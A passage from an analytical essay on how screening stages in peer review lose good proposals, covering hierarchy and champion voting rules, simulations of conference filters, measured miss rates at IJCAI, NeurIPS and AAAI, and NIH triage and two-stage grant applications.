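| Rule | Good proposals accepted (of 20) | Bad proposals accepted (of 180) | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 14 | 36 | 200 |
| Hierarchy: both of two judges must approve | 10 | 7 | 250 |
| Polyarchy: either of two judges can approve | 18 | 65 | 350 |
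| Majority of three judges | 16 | 19 | 600 |

The hierarchy accepts far fewer bad proposals than the polyarchy, but it also rejects half the good ones. The hierarchy is stricter whatever figures are chosen. If each judge approves a proposal with probability p, where p is between 0 and 1 but not equal to either, a two-level hierarchy approves it with probability p², which is lower than p, while a two-judge polyarchy approves it with probability 1 − (1 − p)², which is higher than p.

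In this example, switching from the hierarchy to the polyarchy approves about 8 more good proposals and 58 more bad ones, so the switch is worthwhile only if a good project gains about seven times as much as a bad one wastes. The hierarchy also takes less reviewing when most proposals are bad, because its second judge reads only the 50 proposals that the first approved, compared with the 150 rejected proposals that the second judge reads in the polyarchy. A funder with many weak proposals and few reviewers therefore has good reasons to choose a hierarchy, such as a junior screen followed by an expert panel.

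In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz extended the analysis to committees, which can require any level of agreement between the two extremes, and weighed the gains from more evaluation against its cost. In the table, a majority of three makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single judge, but it needs three times as many readings. It also raises the chances of only those proposals that each judge is more likely than not to approve, and good but unusual proposals may not be among them.

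A field with several independent funders resembles a polyarchy even if each funder is a hierarchy. A good proposal with a 49% chance at each of two such funders has a 74% chance of winning money from at least one, if the funders' mistakes are independent.

### Which proposals a screen costs

A screen costs a proposal an award only if the juniors reject it and the experts would have approved it. If the two groups judge it independently, the loss is:

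chance lost to the screen = probability that experts approve × probability that juniors reject

Three invented proposals show how much this can vary.

| Proposal | Experts approve | Juniors approve | Chance of an award with the screen | Chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 80% | 48% | 12 points |
| Unconventional, and experts like it | 60% | 20% | 12% | 48 points |
| Unconventional, and experts dislike it too | 10% | 20% | 2% | 8 points |

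The screen cuts both unconventional proposals' chances by four-fifths. But if the funder removed the screen, it would fund 48 more out of every 100 proposals like the second and only eight more out of every 100 like the third. A funder whose experts dislike unconventional work as much as its juniors do would gain little by removing the screen. To fund more of this work, it would have to choose different experts or give them different instructions.

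If juniors and experts decide independently and approve a proposal with the same probability p, adding the junior screen lowers its chance of approval from p to p². This loss, p(1 − p), is at most 25 percentage points. It can be larger only if the two groups approve the proposal with different probabilities.

Average approval rates for a whole group of proposals can hide such differences. Suppose juniors and experts each approve half of all unconventional proposals. If every proposal has a 50% chance of approval from each group, the screen eliminates 25 awards per 100 proposals. If both groups approve 90% of one half of the proposals and 10% of the other half, it eliminates only nine. If the juniors instead approve 90% of the half that the experts mostly reject and 10% of the other half, it eliminates 41. To tell these cases apart, a funder needs both groups to judge the same proposals.

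A funder with a fixed budget usually makes the same number of awards with or without a screen. If the screen removes a proposal that would have been funded, the award therefore goes to another applicant, typically one whose proposal the junior reviewers preferred. The experts' approval rates in the table should likewise be read as chances against all other applicants, because a proposal that survives a screen faces fewer rivals.

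### Averages, vetoes and champions

The effect of a screen also depends on how it combines scores. Suppose two reviewers independently score each of two proposals, A and B. Both would average 6 if enough people scored them, but reviewers nearly agree about A (standard deviation 0.5) and strongly disagree about B (standard deviation 2.5). The table shows each proposal's chance of passing if scores follow a normal distribution.

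| Rule | A (little dispute) | B (much dispute) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 5 | 99.8% | 71% |
| Both scores at least 5 | 96% | 43% |
| One score at least 5 | 99.9% | 88% |
| Average of at least 7 | 0.2% | 29% |
| Both scores at least 7 | under 0.1% | 12% |
| One score at least 7 | 4% | 57% |

B gets more unusually low scores and more unusually high ones. A proposal whose long-run average is above the cut-off is rejected only if its scores are unusually low, so a lenient screen that uses averages or vetoes hurts disputed proposals relative to undisputed ones. A strict screen can favour them, because a proposal whose average is below the cut-off passes only if its scores are unusually high. B still has a better chance with the lenient screen (71%) than with the strict one (29%).

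Adding reviewers raises B's chances if the funder averages their scores, but lowers them if any reviewer can veto a proposal. With ten reviewers and a cut-off of 5, B passes 90% of the time on its average score, but only 1.5% of the time if every score must reach the cut-off. A funder that adds reviewers to be careful, but lets any of them block a proposal, will reject almost all proposals that reviewers disagree about.

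Conferences can use a first stage of review to reject papers with little chance of acceptance, as the AI conference AAAI did in 2021, or to identify borderline papers that need more reviewers. *Near-Optimal Reviewer Splitting in Two-Phase Paper Reviewing and Conference Experiment Design* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lists both uses.

A champion rule, under which one good score is enough, helps unconventional proposals only if reviewers disagree about them. Boudreau's team at the medical school found that reviewers disagreed no more about novel proposals than about ordinary ones. The rule can do little for a proposal that almost no reviewer likes, such as a third proposal, C, whose scores average 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5. With a cut-off of 5, C passes 0.2% of the time on its average score and 4% of the time under the champion rule.

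Records from a startup accelerator, a programme that gives young companies money and training in return for shares, show how a veto could exclude companies that would otherwise be funded. *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?* (Fitzgerald and Ray, 2025) examines 9,068 applications to a large American accelerator between 2017 and 2019. A junior employee read each application first and decided whether to request a detailed questionnaire. The records contain 1,562 questionnaires. The firm expected all its staff to score them out of 100 without consulting one another, and it interviewed the startups with the best averages. A typical startup had nine scores, with a standard deviation of about 17 points between scores for the same startup. If the firm had used each startup's lowest score instead of its average, almost half of the 120 companies it eventually funded might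 not have reached an interview.

That figure is about the scoring round, not the junior employee's decisions. The other staff scored only the questionnaires, so the records cannot show how many good startups the junior employee rejected.

### When one supporter is enough

Some investors who look for rare, very large successes use a champion rule, which lets a single partner approve an investment. *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation* (Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 55 of the largest American venture capital firms, and 35 replied. For the youngest companies, 60% of the firms let one partner go ahead whatever the others think, and another 30% do so unless someone vetoes the investment. Only 20% use a champion rule for slightly older companies, and fewer still for mature ones. In *Catching outliers*, a later version of the paper, firms say they use the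 rule to catch exceptional companies.

Malenko and colleagues built a model to explain this. Each partner sees one aspect of a company, such as its team or its product, and the company's value is the sum of the aspects' values. If those values follow a normal distribution, an outstanding company is usually very good in several respects, so most partners will vote for it. But if the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common, an outstanding company usually has one extraordinary strength and is mediocre otherwise. Most partners then see a mediocre aspect and vote no.

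In a numerical example with five partners and 25 investments, the chance that at least one investment returned ten times its cost was 55.7% under a champion rule (one partner's support is enough), 20.2% under majority voting and 15% if all partners had to agree. The champion rule's advantage disappears if partners push pet projects for private reasons.

The argument applies to research proposals if a few projects produce most of the value and reviewers notice different things. Three students with similar training who read the same one-page outline may all notice the same things, and if so, one student's enthusiasm is more likely to be noise. But a champion rule is easier to justify in a first round than in a final one, because a mistaken champion at the screening stage wastes only an expert's reading time, whereas a mistaken venture capitalist loses the whole investment.

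Fitzgerald and Ray tested the two rules on the accelerator's final round. They compared 48 startups that the accelerator funded because of their average scores with 63 that it turned down but would have funded if it had used each startup's highest score. The 48 were less likely to go out of business and raised more follow-on funding, but there was some evidence that the highest-score rule was better at finding the biggest successes. The comparison is biased in favour of averages, because only the 48 received the accelerator's money and training. A highest score is also only a rough substitute for a partner who argues for a company.

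Students who champion proposals may also favour applicants who share their background. When the accelerator's judges worked alone, they gave scores 8–11% higher to startups with a founder who shared their gender, ethnicity or university. This favouritism was no longer detectable once judges interviewed founders together and discussed them. Hiding applicants' names would reduce the risk among students.

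Reviewers may also become more cautious when they know that one yes vote is enough to approve a proposal. *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure*, by Piezunka and Schilke, describes how the venture capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson adopted a one-vote rule because it was missing promising companies. Its partners then became much less willing to vote yes, and the change did not have the effect the firm wanted. Piezunka and Schilke also ran experiments in which participants played partners in an investment firm. Lowering the number of votes needed made each person less likely to vote for an investment, which partly cancelled the effect of the new rule.

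The percentages for A and B assume that reviewers do not react this way. If each reviewer required a 6 instead of a 5 before saying yes, B's chance under the one-supporter rule would fall from 88% to 75%, only slightly better than the 71% it gets when the funder averages scores. The funder might limit this reaction by asking reviewers for scores without telling them the cut-off.

### A simulated filter with twenty readers

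Conferences are under pressure to save reviewers' time. According to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,122 in 2021 to 21,575 in 2025 and 30,709 in 2026. At three reviews per paper and two hours per review, the 2026 round took about 184,000 hours. Submissions to ICLR's 2027 conference will probably exceed 60,000.

Some conferences have responded by limiting who may submit, a filter that requires no reading. For 2027, ICLR lets an author who has never published at a major venue submit only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei simulated this rule and found that it would block 3.6% of papers and save about 4% of reviewing hours. The blocked papers were about as good as the rest, and authors who had entered the field in the latest cycle led about three-quarters of them.

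They then simulated a different kind of first stage. In their model, every paper has a quality drawn from a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and each reading gives that quality plus a random error. They set the variance of the error at 2.45, so that the averages of two separate sets of three reviews have a correlation of 0.55, as the two NeurIPS committees' scores did in 2014:

1 / (1 + 2.45/3) = 0.55

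With that much error, a single review has a correlation of only 0.54 with a paper's quality.

For every 1,000 submissions, the proposed system works as follows:

1. An AI model checks whether each paper is clearly written and free of basic errors, and turns back 200. This step is optional.
2. An AI model drafts a short summary of each paper, covering the problem, the idea, the claimed result and the evidence offered, and the paper's authors correct and approve it.
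3. Each submission supplies one of its authors as a reader, with no minimum experience. Readers put summaries in order, ten at a time, until twenty people have ranked each paper.
4. The 300 best-ranked papers receive three full reviews each. The conference accepts 245 of them, using both the reviews and the earlier rankings.

In the simulation, the new system raises the chance of acceptance for a paper in the top 3–10% to 95.5%, from 74% under the present system. For a paper in the bottom half, the chance falls from 5% to 0.3%. Expert time falls from 6 hours per submission to 3.4.

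The new system can be a hierarchy and still reject fewer good papers without contradicting Sah and Stiglitz, because it also replaces three noisy readings with twenty, and averaging them removes most of the random error. In the simulation, the AI check and the summary stage together remove only about 3% of papers in the top 3–10%. The final stage also keeps using the summary rankings, so a paper's result doesn't depend entirely on a new set of judges. When the simulation ignores those rankings and orders the finalists by their full reviews alone, acceptance in this group falls to 91%.

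A first stage with few readers would be much riskier. The least time-consuming version that matched the present system took two hours per submission and accepted 63% of the papers that belonged in the top quarter. If its readers' error variance was twice what was assumed, that share fell to 56%.

The main weakness of the simulation is that nobody has measured how well people can rank papers from summaries. It assumes that a reader learns as much about a paper from six minutes with a summary as from a two-hour review, which seems generous. But even with three times the assumed error variance in the summary rankings, papers in the top 3–10% would still have an 86% chance of acceptance. If readers of the same paper shared some of their errors, the chance would be about 82%.

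The simulation is less informative about unconventional work. It gives every paper the same amount of random error, so no paper divides reviewers as B does. It also defines quality as what readers' judgements have in common, so if all readers undervalue an unfamiliar method, the model rates papers that use it as worse and counts their rejection as a success.

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei demonstrated the problem with another shared taste, a liking for polished presentation. When they added this to the present system, committees agreed more, with a rerun repeating 56% of acceptances instead of 50%. But their choices got worse, as the chance of acceptance for a paper in the top 3–10% fell from 75% to 66%. The new system was barely affected, but only because the simulation assumed that the standard summaries would hide presentation. A summary cannot hide an unfamiliar idea, because it has to describe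 the idea.

A shared prejudice could do more damage in the new system than in the present one. Suppose a paper belongs in the top 5%, but every reader marks it down by 1.5 standard deviations of quality, so it looks only slightly better than average. A rough calculation with the model's error levels gives it about a 19% chance of acceptance today and about 5% in the new system. With three reviewers, random errors could still raise its score enough for it to be accepted, but that is much less likely with twenty rankings.

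## How many good papers have conference screens thrown out?

Three large AI conferences have tested how many acceptable papers their screens lost. Their figures imply miss rates of about 3% at NeurIPS 2020, 5% at AAAI 2021 and 24% at IJCAI 2020. The losses depended on how carefully people read in the first round and how many papers they had to reject. None of the screens used only junior reviewers, and none of the tests recorded whether the lost papers were unconventional.

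### Ten minutes per paper at IJCAI 2020

The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) received 5,147 submissions in 2020, more than its committee could review in full. *Lessons learned from Summary Reject phase* (Bessiere, 2021) describes the screen that Bessiere introduced as programme chair. After removing papers that broke the rules, he sent each of the remaining 4,804 to seven or ten senior committee members, who normally oversee reviewers. He asked them to spend five to ten minutes on each paper and vote on whether it deserved full review. An area chair then decided, either from the votes alone or after looking at the paper.

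The analysis covers 4,734 papers, of which the chairs rejected 2,268 and passed 2,466. To measure how many good papers the screen discarded, Bessiere picked 100 of the rejected papers at random and sent them to full review under a different senior member and a different area chair. The conference accepted eight of them.

The screen wrongly rejected about 181 papers, which is only 8% of its 2,268 rejects but a much larger share of the acceptable papers. The conference accepted 583 of the papers that had passed, so the screen rejected about 181 of 764 acceptable papers, a miss rate of roughly 24%.

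That figure is very uncertain because it depends on only eight papers. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from 3.5% to 15%, so the screen may have rejected between 80 and 344 acceptable papers. The miss rate could be as low as 12% or as high as 37%. For comparison, the normal model gives a miss rate of about 14% for screening by a full committee that agreed with the final committee as closely as the two NeurIPS committees agreed with each other in 2021.

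A conference with limited places could not have accepted all 181 lost papers. If it had reviewed everything and still accepted only 583 papers, about 138 of the lost papers would have got in, assuming they were as good as the others. Each would have displaced another paper, so the miss rate would still be 24%. The rate would be lower if the lost papers were weaker.

### Votes, chairs and misjudged papers

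The audit also allows a comparison between the senior members' votes and the chairs' decisions.

| Votes for full review | Passed by the chair | Accepted | Rejected by the chair | Audited | Accepted after audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least half | 2,442 | 582 (23.8%) | 1,109 | 42 | 4 (9.5%) |
| Fewer than half | 24 | 1 (4.2%) | 1,159 | 58 | 4 (6.9%) |

The chairs overruled the votes 1,109 times to reject a paper and only 24 times to keep one. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, the screen was close to a hierarchy. These rejections kept the workload down, since the voters alone would have sent three-quarters of the papers to full review.

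Bessiere calculated what would have happened if the conference had ignored the chairs and passed every paper with about two-thirds of the votes in its favour. That rule would have sent 2,592 papers to full review, 126 more than the chairs did. It would have passed 12 of the 100 audited papers, including two that the conference accepted, and dropped 153 papers that the chairs had passed, including 18 that the conference accepted. Scaling the audit up to all the rejected papers suggests that the rule would have saved about 45 acceptable papers and lost 18, cutting the miss rate from 24% to about 20%. It would also have saved the chairs' time. But the estimated gain depends on two papers, so the votes may not have been better than the chairs' decisions.

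The votes predicted the final decisions fairly well on average. When papers were grouped by their share of yes votes, the rank correlation between that share and the acceptance rate was 0.85 across the 33 groups. Decisions on individual papers were much harder to predict. The conference accepted only 25 of the 112 fully reviewed papers with 70% of votes in favour.

Bessiere then read the reviews and discussions of the eight audited papers that the conference had accepted. He thought only two were clear screening mistakes. Each had received one "accept" and three "weak accepts" from its full reviewers. Two others were borderline papers that a generous senior member had let through. Another two had reviews that did not seem to justify acceptance. One had misleading keywords, chosen to avoid specialist reviewers, and the last seemed off-topic.

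Two clear mistakes in 100 would mean about 45 good papers lost instead of 181. But comparing those 45 with all 583 accepted papers would be unfair, because Bessiere did not reread the accepted papers in the same way, and some of them were probably borderline too. He had also designed the screen himself.

The off-topic paper comes closest to being unconventional. The voters doubted that it belonged at the conference, while its full reviewers thought it was strong but extremely narrow. Bessiere sided with the voters, noting that the paper cited nothing from any major AI conference. These facts are also consistent with hurried voters dismissing good work because it drew on literature they did not know.

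Bessiere also noticed that the voters complained of "lack of novelty" far more often than full reviewers normally do, and mentioned technical flaws less often. They were apparently trying to remove routine work, which should help papers that look new, but someone who spends ten minutes on a paper can easily miss what is new about it. Four of the seven voters opposed one of the 24 papers that chairs rescued, all four citing a lack of novelty. Its area chair saved it because it had an important application, and its full reviewers gave it a "strong accept", an "accept" and two "weak accepts".

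### A lenient screen at NeurIPS

NeurIPS tested desk rejection, which means rejecting a paper without sending it to reviewers, before adopting it. In 2019 the organisers asked area chairs to name the weakest quarter of their papers before seeing any reviews, and to say how confident they were. Half the chairs took part and made 808 recommendations, which the organisers compared with the final decisions. NeurIPS (2019) reported that only the most confident recommendations looked safe to follow, and that these would have removed less than 4% of submissions even if every chair had taken part.

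The conference went further the next year. NeurIPS's *AC & SAC Guidelines* gave area chairs, who had about 20 papers each, two weeks to nominate papers for desk rejection, and more senior chairs another week to check the nominations. Totals in Yuan's (2020) *Google, Stanford, & MIT Top NeurIPS 2020 Accepted Papers List* imply about 1,100 desk rejections, or 11–12% of submissions. The conference accepted 1,903 papers.

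Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2021*, report experimental evidence that roughly 6% of the desk-rejected papers would have been accepted after full review. They do not give the sample size. Six per cent of 1,100 is 66 papers, so the miss rate was about 3%.

IJCAI and NeurIPS had similar error rates among rejects, at 8% and 6%, but IJCAI's miss rate was about seven times as high. IJCAI rejected nearly half its submissions at the first stage, while NeurIPS rejected about one in nine.

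Even so, NeurIPS dropped desk rejection in 2021 because it had wrongly rejected some papers and took up area chairs' time. Synced's *Poorly-Explained NeurIPS 2020 Desk-Rejects Peeve ML Researchers* (2020) also quotes several authors who were angry that chairs could reject a paper by ticking a box beside a one-sentence reason. By 2025, according to *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* (2025), rejection after a quick read had become less common than more systematic rules, such as limits on how many papers each author may submit.

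### Two full reviews at AAAI 2021

AAAI 2021 used a more careful first stage. Leyton-Brown, Mausam and colleagues, who ran it, describe it in *Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences* (2022). Each paper first went to two reviewers, who wrote full reviews. If both recommended rejection with enough confidence, the conference rejected the paper and sent the authors both reviews. Every other paper went to at least two more reviewers, followed by an author reply and a discussion.

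This first stage rejected 2,615 of 7,133 papers, or 37%. Compared with giving every paper three reviews, it freed 2,615 reviews for the papers still in contention. That made decisions less arbitrary, because the average of three reviews for a paper near the acceptance threshold could vary by as much as two points out of ten depending on who reviewed it.

Leyton-Brown and colleagues looked at papers that the conference had promoted regardless of their scores, rather than auditing a random sample of the rejected papers. The conference promoted a paper this way when its first-stage reviews were missing or not confident enough. It promoted 231 such papers and eventually accepted 16 of them.

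Each of these papers ended up with at least four confident reviews, so the team could calculate how often it would have failed the first stage if two of those reviewers, picked at random, had read it first. Suppose a paper received four reviews, two of them negative, and was eventually accepted. Only one of the six possible pairs of reviews contains both negative ones, so the paper had a one-in-six chance of a false rejection. The team used these calculations to estimate that the conference would have accepted 2.9% of the papers it rejected in the first stage.

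The first-stage screen at AAAI 2021 threw out about 76 papers that would otherwise have been accepted. Synced's *AAAI 2021 Announces Paper Totals* (2020) gives 1,692 acceptances, but 268 of those papers had skipped the screen because they came with reviews from another conference. The remaining 1,424 had passed it, so its miss rate was about 5% (76 of 1,500 good papers).

The estimate has two weaknesses. Only accepted papers with at least two negative reviews can count as false rejections, so the 2.9% is based on at most 16 papers, and its margin of error must be wide. The promoted papers also seem unlike the rest, since the conference accepted 7% of them, compared with 20% of all papers that entered the first stage. If they were weaker than average, the true error rate is probably higher than 2.9%. They may also have included more papers on unusual topics, which are harder to match with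 confident reviewers.

The confidence rule may protect unconventional work, because two reviewers who dislike a paper but feel unsure about it cannot reject it. A junior screen could adopt the same rule. Students at NIPS 2016 reported less confidence than senior researchers, so they would probably reject fewer papers under it, but they would also pass more weak ones. The rule does not protect a paper from a reviewer who is confident but wrong, and authors at AAAI could not reply before a first-stage rejection. PLDI, a programming languages conference, lets authors respond before it makes first-stage decisions.

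ICML created an earlier two-phase system because in 2009 it had more papers than its trusted reviewers could handle, and its chairs feared that people who did not fully understand a paper would reject it. Authors could reply to the first reviews and say which area chair they wanted for the second phase. ICML dropped the system in 2011, apparently because it required too much manual work.

### Why scores fall in the second round

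Reviewers in AAAI's second phase gave scores 0.29 points lower, on a ten-point scale, than first-phase reviewers had. Scores can fall even if both groups judge the same way, so a funder that saw this pattern could not conclude from it alone that its experts were stricter than its juniors.

Suppose a set of papers all deserve a 4, and two reviewers each give every paper a 3 or a 5 with equal probability. A paper with two 3s is rejected after the first round. The remaining papers have scores of 3 and 5, 5 and 3, or 5 and 5, so their first-round average is 4.33. New reviewers will give them an average of 4, because the papers' first-round scores were partly luck.

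To see how much of the 0.29 points this could explain, Leyton-Brown and colleagues simulated papers whose true scores had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and reviewers whose errors had a standard deviation of 1.3. Selection alone produced a drop of 0.18 points. But their simulated screen removed only about 20% of papers, and the real one removed 37%. With a cutoff that removes 37%, the same model gives a drop of about 0.35, enough to explain the whole gap.

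The conference's data fit this explanation. Scores in the two phases did not detectably differ among 1,583 papers that had at most one negative review and so would have passed the screen regardless of who reviewed them first.

### Comparing the three screens

| Conference | First reading | Share rejected | Error rate among rejects | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJCAI 2020 | Quick votes by 7 or 10 senior members, then a chair's decision | 48% | 8% | 24% |
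| NeurIPS 2020 | Light read by an area chair, checked by a senior one | 11–12% | 6% | 3% |
| AAAI 2021 | Two full reviews | 37% | 2.9% | 5% |

AAAI's screen rejected more than a third of submissions but appears to have lost far fewer good papers than IJCAI's. More careful reading could explain the difference, but so could AAAI's more lenient rule, under which one favourable review was enough to save a paper. The true difference could be smaller, because only IJCAI's estimate comes from a random sample.

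The quick votes also saved less time than they seem to have. Seven to ten senior researchers spent five to ten minutes each on a paper, or 35 to 100 minutes in total. None of that work replaced a full review later, whereas AAAI's two first-stage reviews counted towards the final decision.

IJCAI and NeurIPS relied on senior people. AAAI had a mixed pool of nearly 10,000 reviewers, and its matching software favoured assignments that gave each paper at least one experienced reviewer. Replacing these readers with juniors could raise or lower the miss rate. A program that has one student read each proposal for ten minutes, and rejects half, would have fewer votes per proposal than IJCAI and less careful reading than AAAI. Its miss rate would probably exceed 24% even if the student judged as well as a senior researcher.

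### Highly cited papers that journals rejected

The conference estimates treat a later committee's decision as correct. Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) judged papers by their citations instead. They followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet*. The journals published 62 of them, and other journals later published 757 of the rest.

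Papers that the journals' reviewers liked better generally gained more citations. But the journals had rejected the 14 most cited manuscripts, 12 of them without peer review.

Those numbers are less surprising given how much the journals rejected. Of the 1,008 manuscripts, 772 (77%) received at least one desk rejection. If editors had no ability to recognise future successes, about 11 of the top 14 would have received one too. The result therefore suggests that editors did not favour the most influential papers in desk rejection decisions, but not that they singled them out for rejection.

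Siler suggested that editors might be afraid of unconventional research. *Does peer review fail to spot outstanding research?* argues that the study has no data to support this, since nobody measured whether the rejected papers were unconventional, and papers can gain many citations for other reasons. A widely used method may attract more citations than a radical idea. Siler, Lee and Bero accept that some of the rejected papers may have suited specialist journals better.

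Journals do seem to recognise weaker papers on average. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reports that rejected manuscripts gained about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. This is compatible with Siler, Lee and Bero's result, because a screen can judge most papers correctly and still reject the few that matter most.

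*Checkability and the Editorial Gate* cites research in which several editors of one journal independently screened the same submissions. They agreed only modestly, and their disagreements came from subjective criteria such as novelty and fit. Another analysis, presented at the Peer Review Congress, covered 110,303 evaluations from *Science* and *Science Advances* and found that a manuscript's success was strongly associated with its authors' institutional prestige and team size. Hurried editors could be using prestige as a shortcut, but prestigious institutions may also submit better papers, so the association doesn't prove bias.

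### How to run an audit sample

Any programme can copy Bessiere's test. The organisers should mix the randomly chosen rejects in with the proposals that passed and not tell the experts which are which, because the ICML novices gave lower scores when they were told of an earlier rejection. The rejects should also be able to win, so that the experts are making real decisions about them.

The number of audited proposals determines how much the organisers can learn. If the screen's error rate among rejects is e, the chance that n randomly chosen rejects include no false rejections is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, after an audit that finds no mistakes:

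highest plausible error rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Rejects audited, with no false rejections found | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Dividing 3 by the number audited gives nearly the same answers. The formula assumes that the audit covers only a small part of the rejected pile, and the limits are slightly lower when it covers a large part.

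The miss rate can be high even when an audit finds no mistakes. The invented funder's juniors rejected 140 of 200 proposals and passed 14 that the experts went on to fund. If the funder audited 20 rejects and found no mistakes, the other rejects could still include 18 fundable proposals, a miss rate of 56%. If it audited 60 and found none, the rest could include at most five, a miss rate of 26%.

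Auditing 60 proposals at six expert hours each would take 360 hours. That would double the experts' work in this example to 720 hours, still well below the 1,200 they would need without a screen. A small programme could instead audit 20 proposals in each of three rounds and combine the results, as long as it kept the same rules and similar reviewers.

The funder would learn little about unconventional proposals from an ordinary audit because it would include so few of them. If 20 of the 140 rejects were unconventional, a random sample of 20 would contain about three. The funder could instead label the unconventional proposals before anyone scores them, then audit all 20 unconventional rejects and a random 30 of the other 120.

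The funder would then have to scale up the two groups separately. Suppose the experts would fund three of the 20 unconventional proposals and one of the 30 others. It would count three losses in the first group and estimate four in the second (120/30 × 1), for a total of seven. Treating all 50 as one random sample would give 11, which is too high because the audit deliberately included a larger share of the unconventional proposals.

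## What have grant funders learned from triage and two-stage applications?

Grant funders have measured the savings from screening more carefully than the loss of good proposals. Two-stage applications cut reviewing costs by 29% at one British programme and applicants' writing time by 38% at a Norwegian foundation. But neither funder sent a sample of rejected outlines to full review, as IJCAI did with 100 rejected papers, so neither can calculate a miss rate.

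### Triage at the NIH

At the NIH, the committee that reviews applications also screens them. At least three members read each application, write critiques and give it a preliminary score from 1 (best) to 9. As NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) explains, the committee normally discusses only the half with the best average scores. All members then score each discussed application, and the average becomes its final score. The other applicants receive the critiques but no final score. The NIH calls this streamlining, and many scientists call it triage. According to NIH's *First-Level Peer Review*, no institute funds half its applications, so discussing the bottom half would waste reviewers' time.

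Triage reduces the time a committee spends discussing applications, but not the time its members spend reading them. A committee has about 20 members and discusses each application for 10 to 15 minutes, so skipping one discussion saves three to five hours of members' combined time. The Swiss National Science Foundation's fellowship panels save more time by also funding the strongest applications without discussion, according to *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* (Bieri, Roser and colleagues, 2021), which also tests a lottery.

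A single committee member can keep an NIH grant application from being excluded. *Streamlined Review Procedures Used In CSR* sets out the rules that the Center for Scientific Review, the NIH's main reviewing office, adopted for ordinary grant applications in February 1995. An application was listed for exclusion if at least two of its assigned reviewers placed it in the lower half. The committee heard the list at the start of its meeting, and an application came off the list if any member objected. *First-Level Peer Review*, a later guide from the NIH's infectious disease institute (NIAID), describes the same right for any member without a conflict of interest.

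This rule lets one member champion an application, but few members are well placed to do so. According to the NIAID guide, usually only the assigned reviewers read the full application before the meeting, while the others mostly read its abstract, aims and statement of significance. So if two of the three assigned reviewers mark down an unusual proposal, it depends on the third liking it enough to speak up.

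When the NIH was introducing triage, Musacchio objected in *Triage At NIH* that it would dismiss up to half of all proposals after a cursory look. He also doubted that the number of applications was what demoralised reviewers, who were used to 12-hour days. "Cursory" reasonably describes what most of the committee does, but it is unfair to the assigned reviewers, who write critiques whether or not the committee discusses the application.

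The NIH has made its triage stricter since then. During a lapse in federal funding in October and November 2025, it cancelled more than 370 meetings scheduled to review over 24,000 applications. To clear the backlog, Reed (2025) announced in *Emergency Modifications to NIH Peer Review* that most committees would discuss only the top third of applications. They would label the middle third "competitive but not discussed", leaving them eligible for funding, and the bottom third "not competitive". NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) extends the arrangement to the January 2027 round, for which the agency already had a record 35,000 applications.

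Under the normal model used earlier, with three reviewers, an application that belongs in the top tenth has about a 2% chance of missing discussion if half of applications are discussed, and about a 9% chance if only a third are. Its chance of landing in the bottom third is well under 1%.

Reed told applicants that the change would not affect their likelihood of funding. That may be true on average, but an application in the middle third now depends on NIH staff. NIH's *My Application Was Scored as “Competitive But Not Discussed” During Review* (2026) explains that staff may recommend it for reasons such as the agency's priorities or the balance of projects the agency already funds. Staff also receive a sentence on how much the committee agreed, which could help them find proposals that divided it. But an unconventional proposal may not fit any announced priority. The notices describe a committee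 vote and do not mention one member's right to rescue an application, so it is unclear whether that right still applies.

In August 2026 the NIH also proposed to stop reporting final scores, even to its own staff. Committees would still score applications, but staff would learn only whether each application was in the top quarter, in the next quarter or not discussed. The agency argues that scores distinguish imperfectly between applications, and notes that the National Science Foundation and other large funders already report categories. The Society for Neuroscience (2026) replied that peer review would become more of an eligibility screen and that administrative priorities would gain influence. The NIH's argument is strongest for applications close to the funding line, where scores predict later results poorly. But withholding the scores would also hide larger differences within each category.

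### Specialists first, generalists second

The NIH has also tried something close to the reverse of a junior screen. In a pilot, two or three specialists wrote critiques of each application by mail, and a panel with broader expertise then met to judge its significance. The specialists could suggest scores, but only the panel's scores counted.

The Center for Scientific Review's *CSR Evaluation Support Services* (2010) reports the views of 76 of the specialists and 20 panel members. Only 20% of the specialists thought the format identified scientific merit better than an ordinary meeting, compared with 40% of the panel members. Another 39% of the specialists and 35% of the panel members saw no difference. More than half the specialists wanted to score applications in the same way as the panel. One panel member complained that some colleagues said they did not have to read the applications.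 He had read one and disagreed sharply with the specialists about its technical merit. The two groups had no contact, so nobody resolved such disagreements.

Nearly all participants were willing to take part again, but only 30% of the specialists thought the format suited the NIH's main research grant. The survey measured satisfaction, not whether the panels chose better projects. The complaints it recorded still point to a problem for any two-stage system, because what reviewers learn at one stage is useless if it does not reach the reviewers at the next. A junior screen that sends experts only a list of the proposals that passed wastes whatever the students noticed.

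For its Transformative Research Award, which supports high-risk projects, the NIH has generalists read proposals first. NIH (2022) describes a version in which an editorial board began by reading only each project's aims, with all names removed. Reviewers read the research strategy in the next phase, and the board later saw it alongside a technical review. The board therefore considers whether an unusual idea would matter before anyone examines its methods in detail.

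### What two-stage applications save

The two most detailed comparisons of one-stage and two-stage applications come from health research. In 2020, Norway's Foundation Dam began asking applicants for a two-page proposal instead of a ten-page one, and requested ten pages only from those who passed. Britain's National Institute for Health Research (NIHR), since renamed, switched its Research for Patient Benefit programme to two stages in 2015. *Assessing health research grant applications* (Morgan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) compares the eight funding rounds before that change with eight afterwards.

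| | Foundation Dam | NIHR programme |
|---|---|---|
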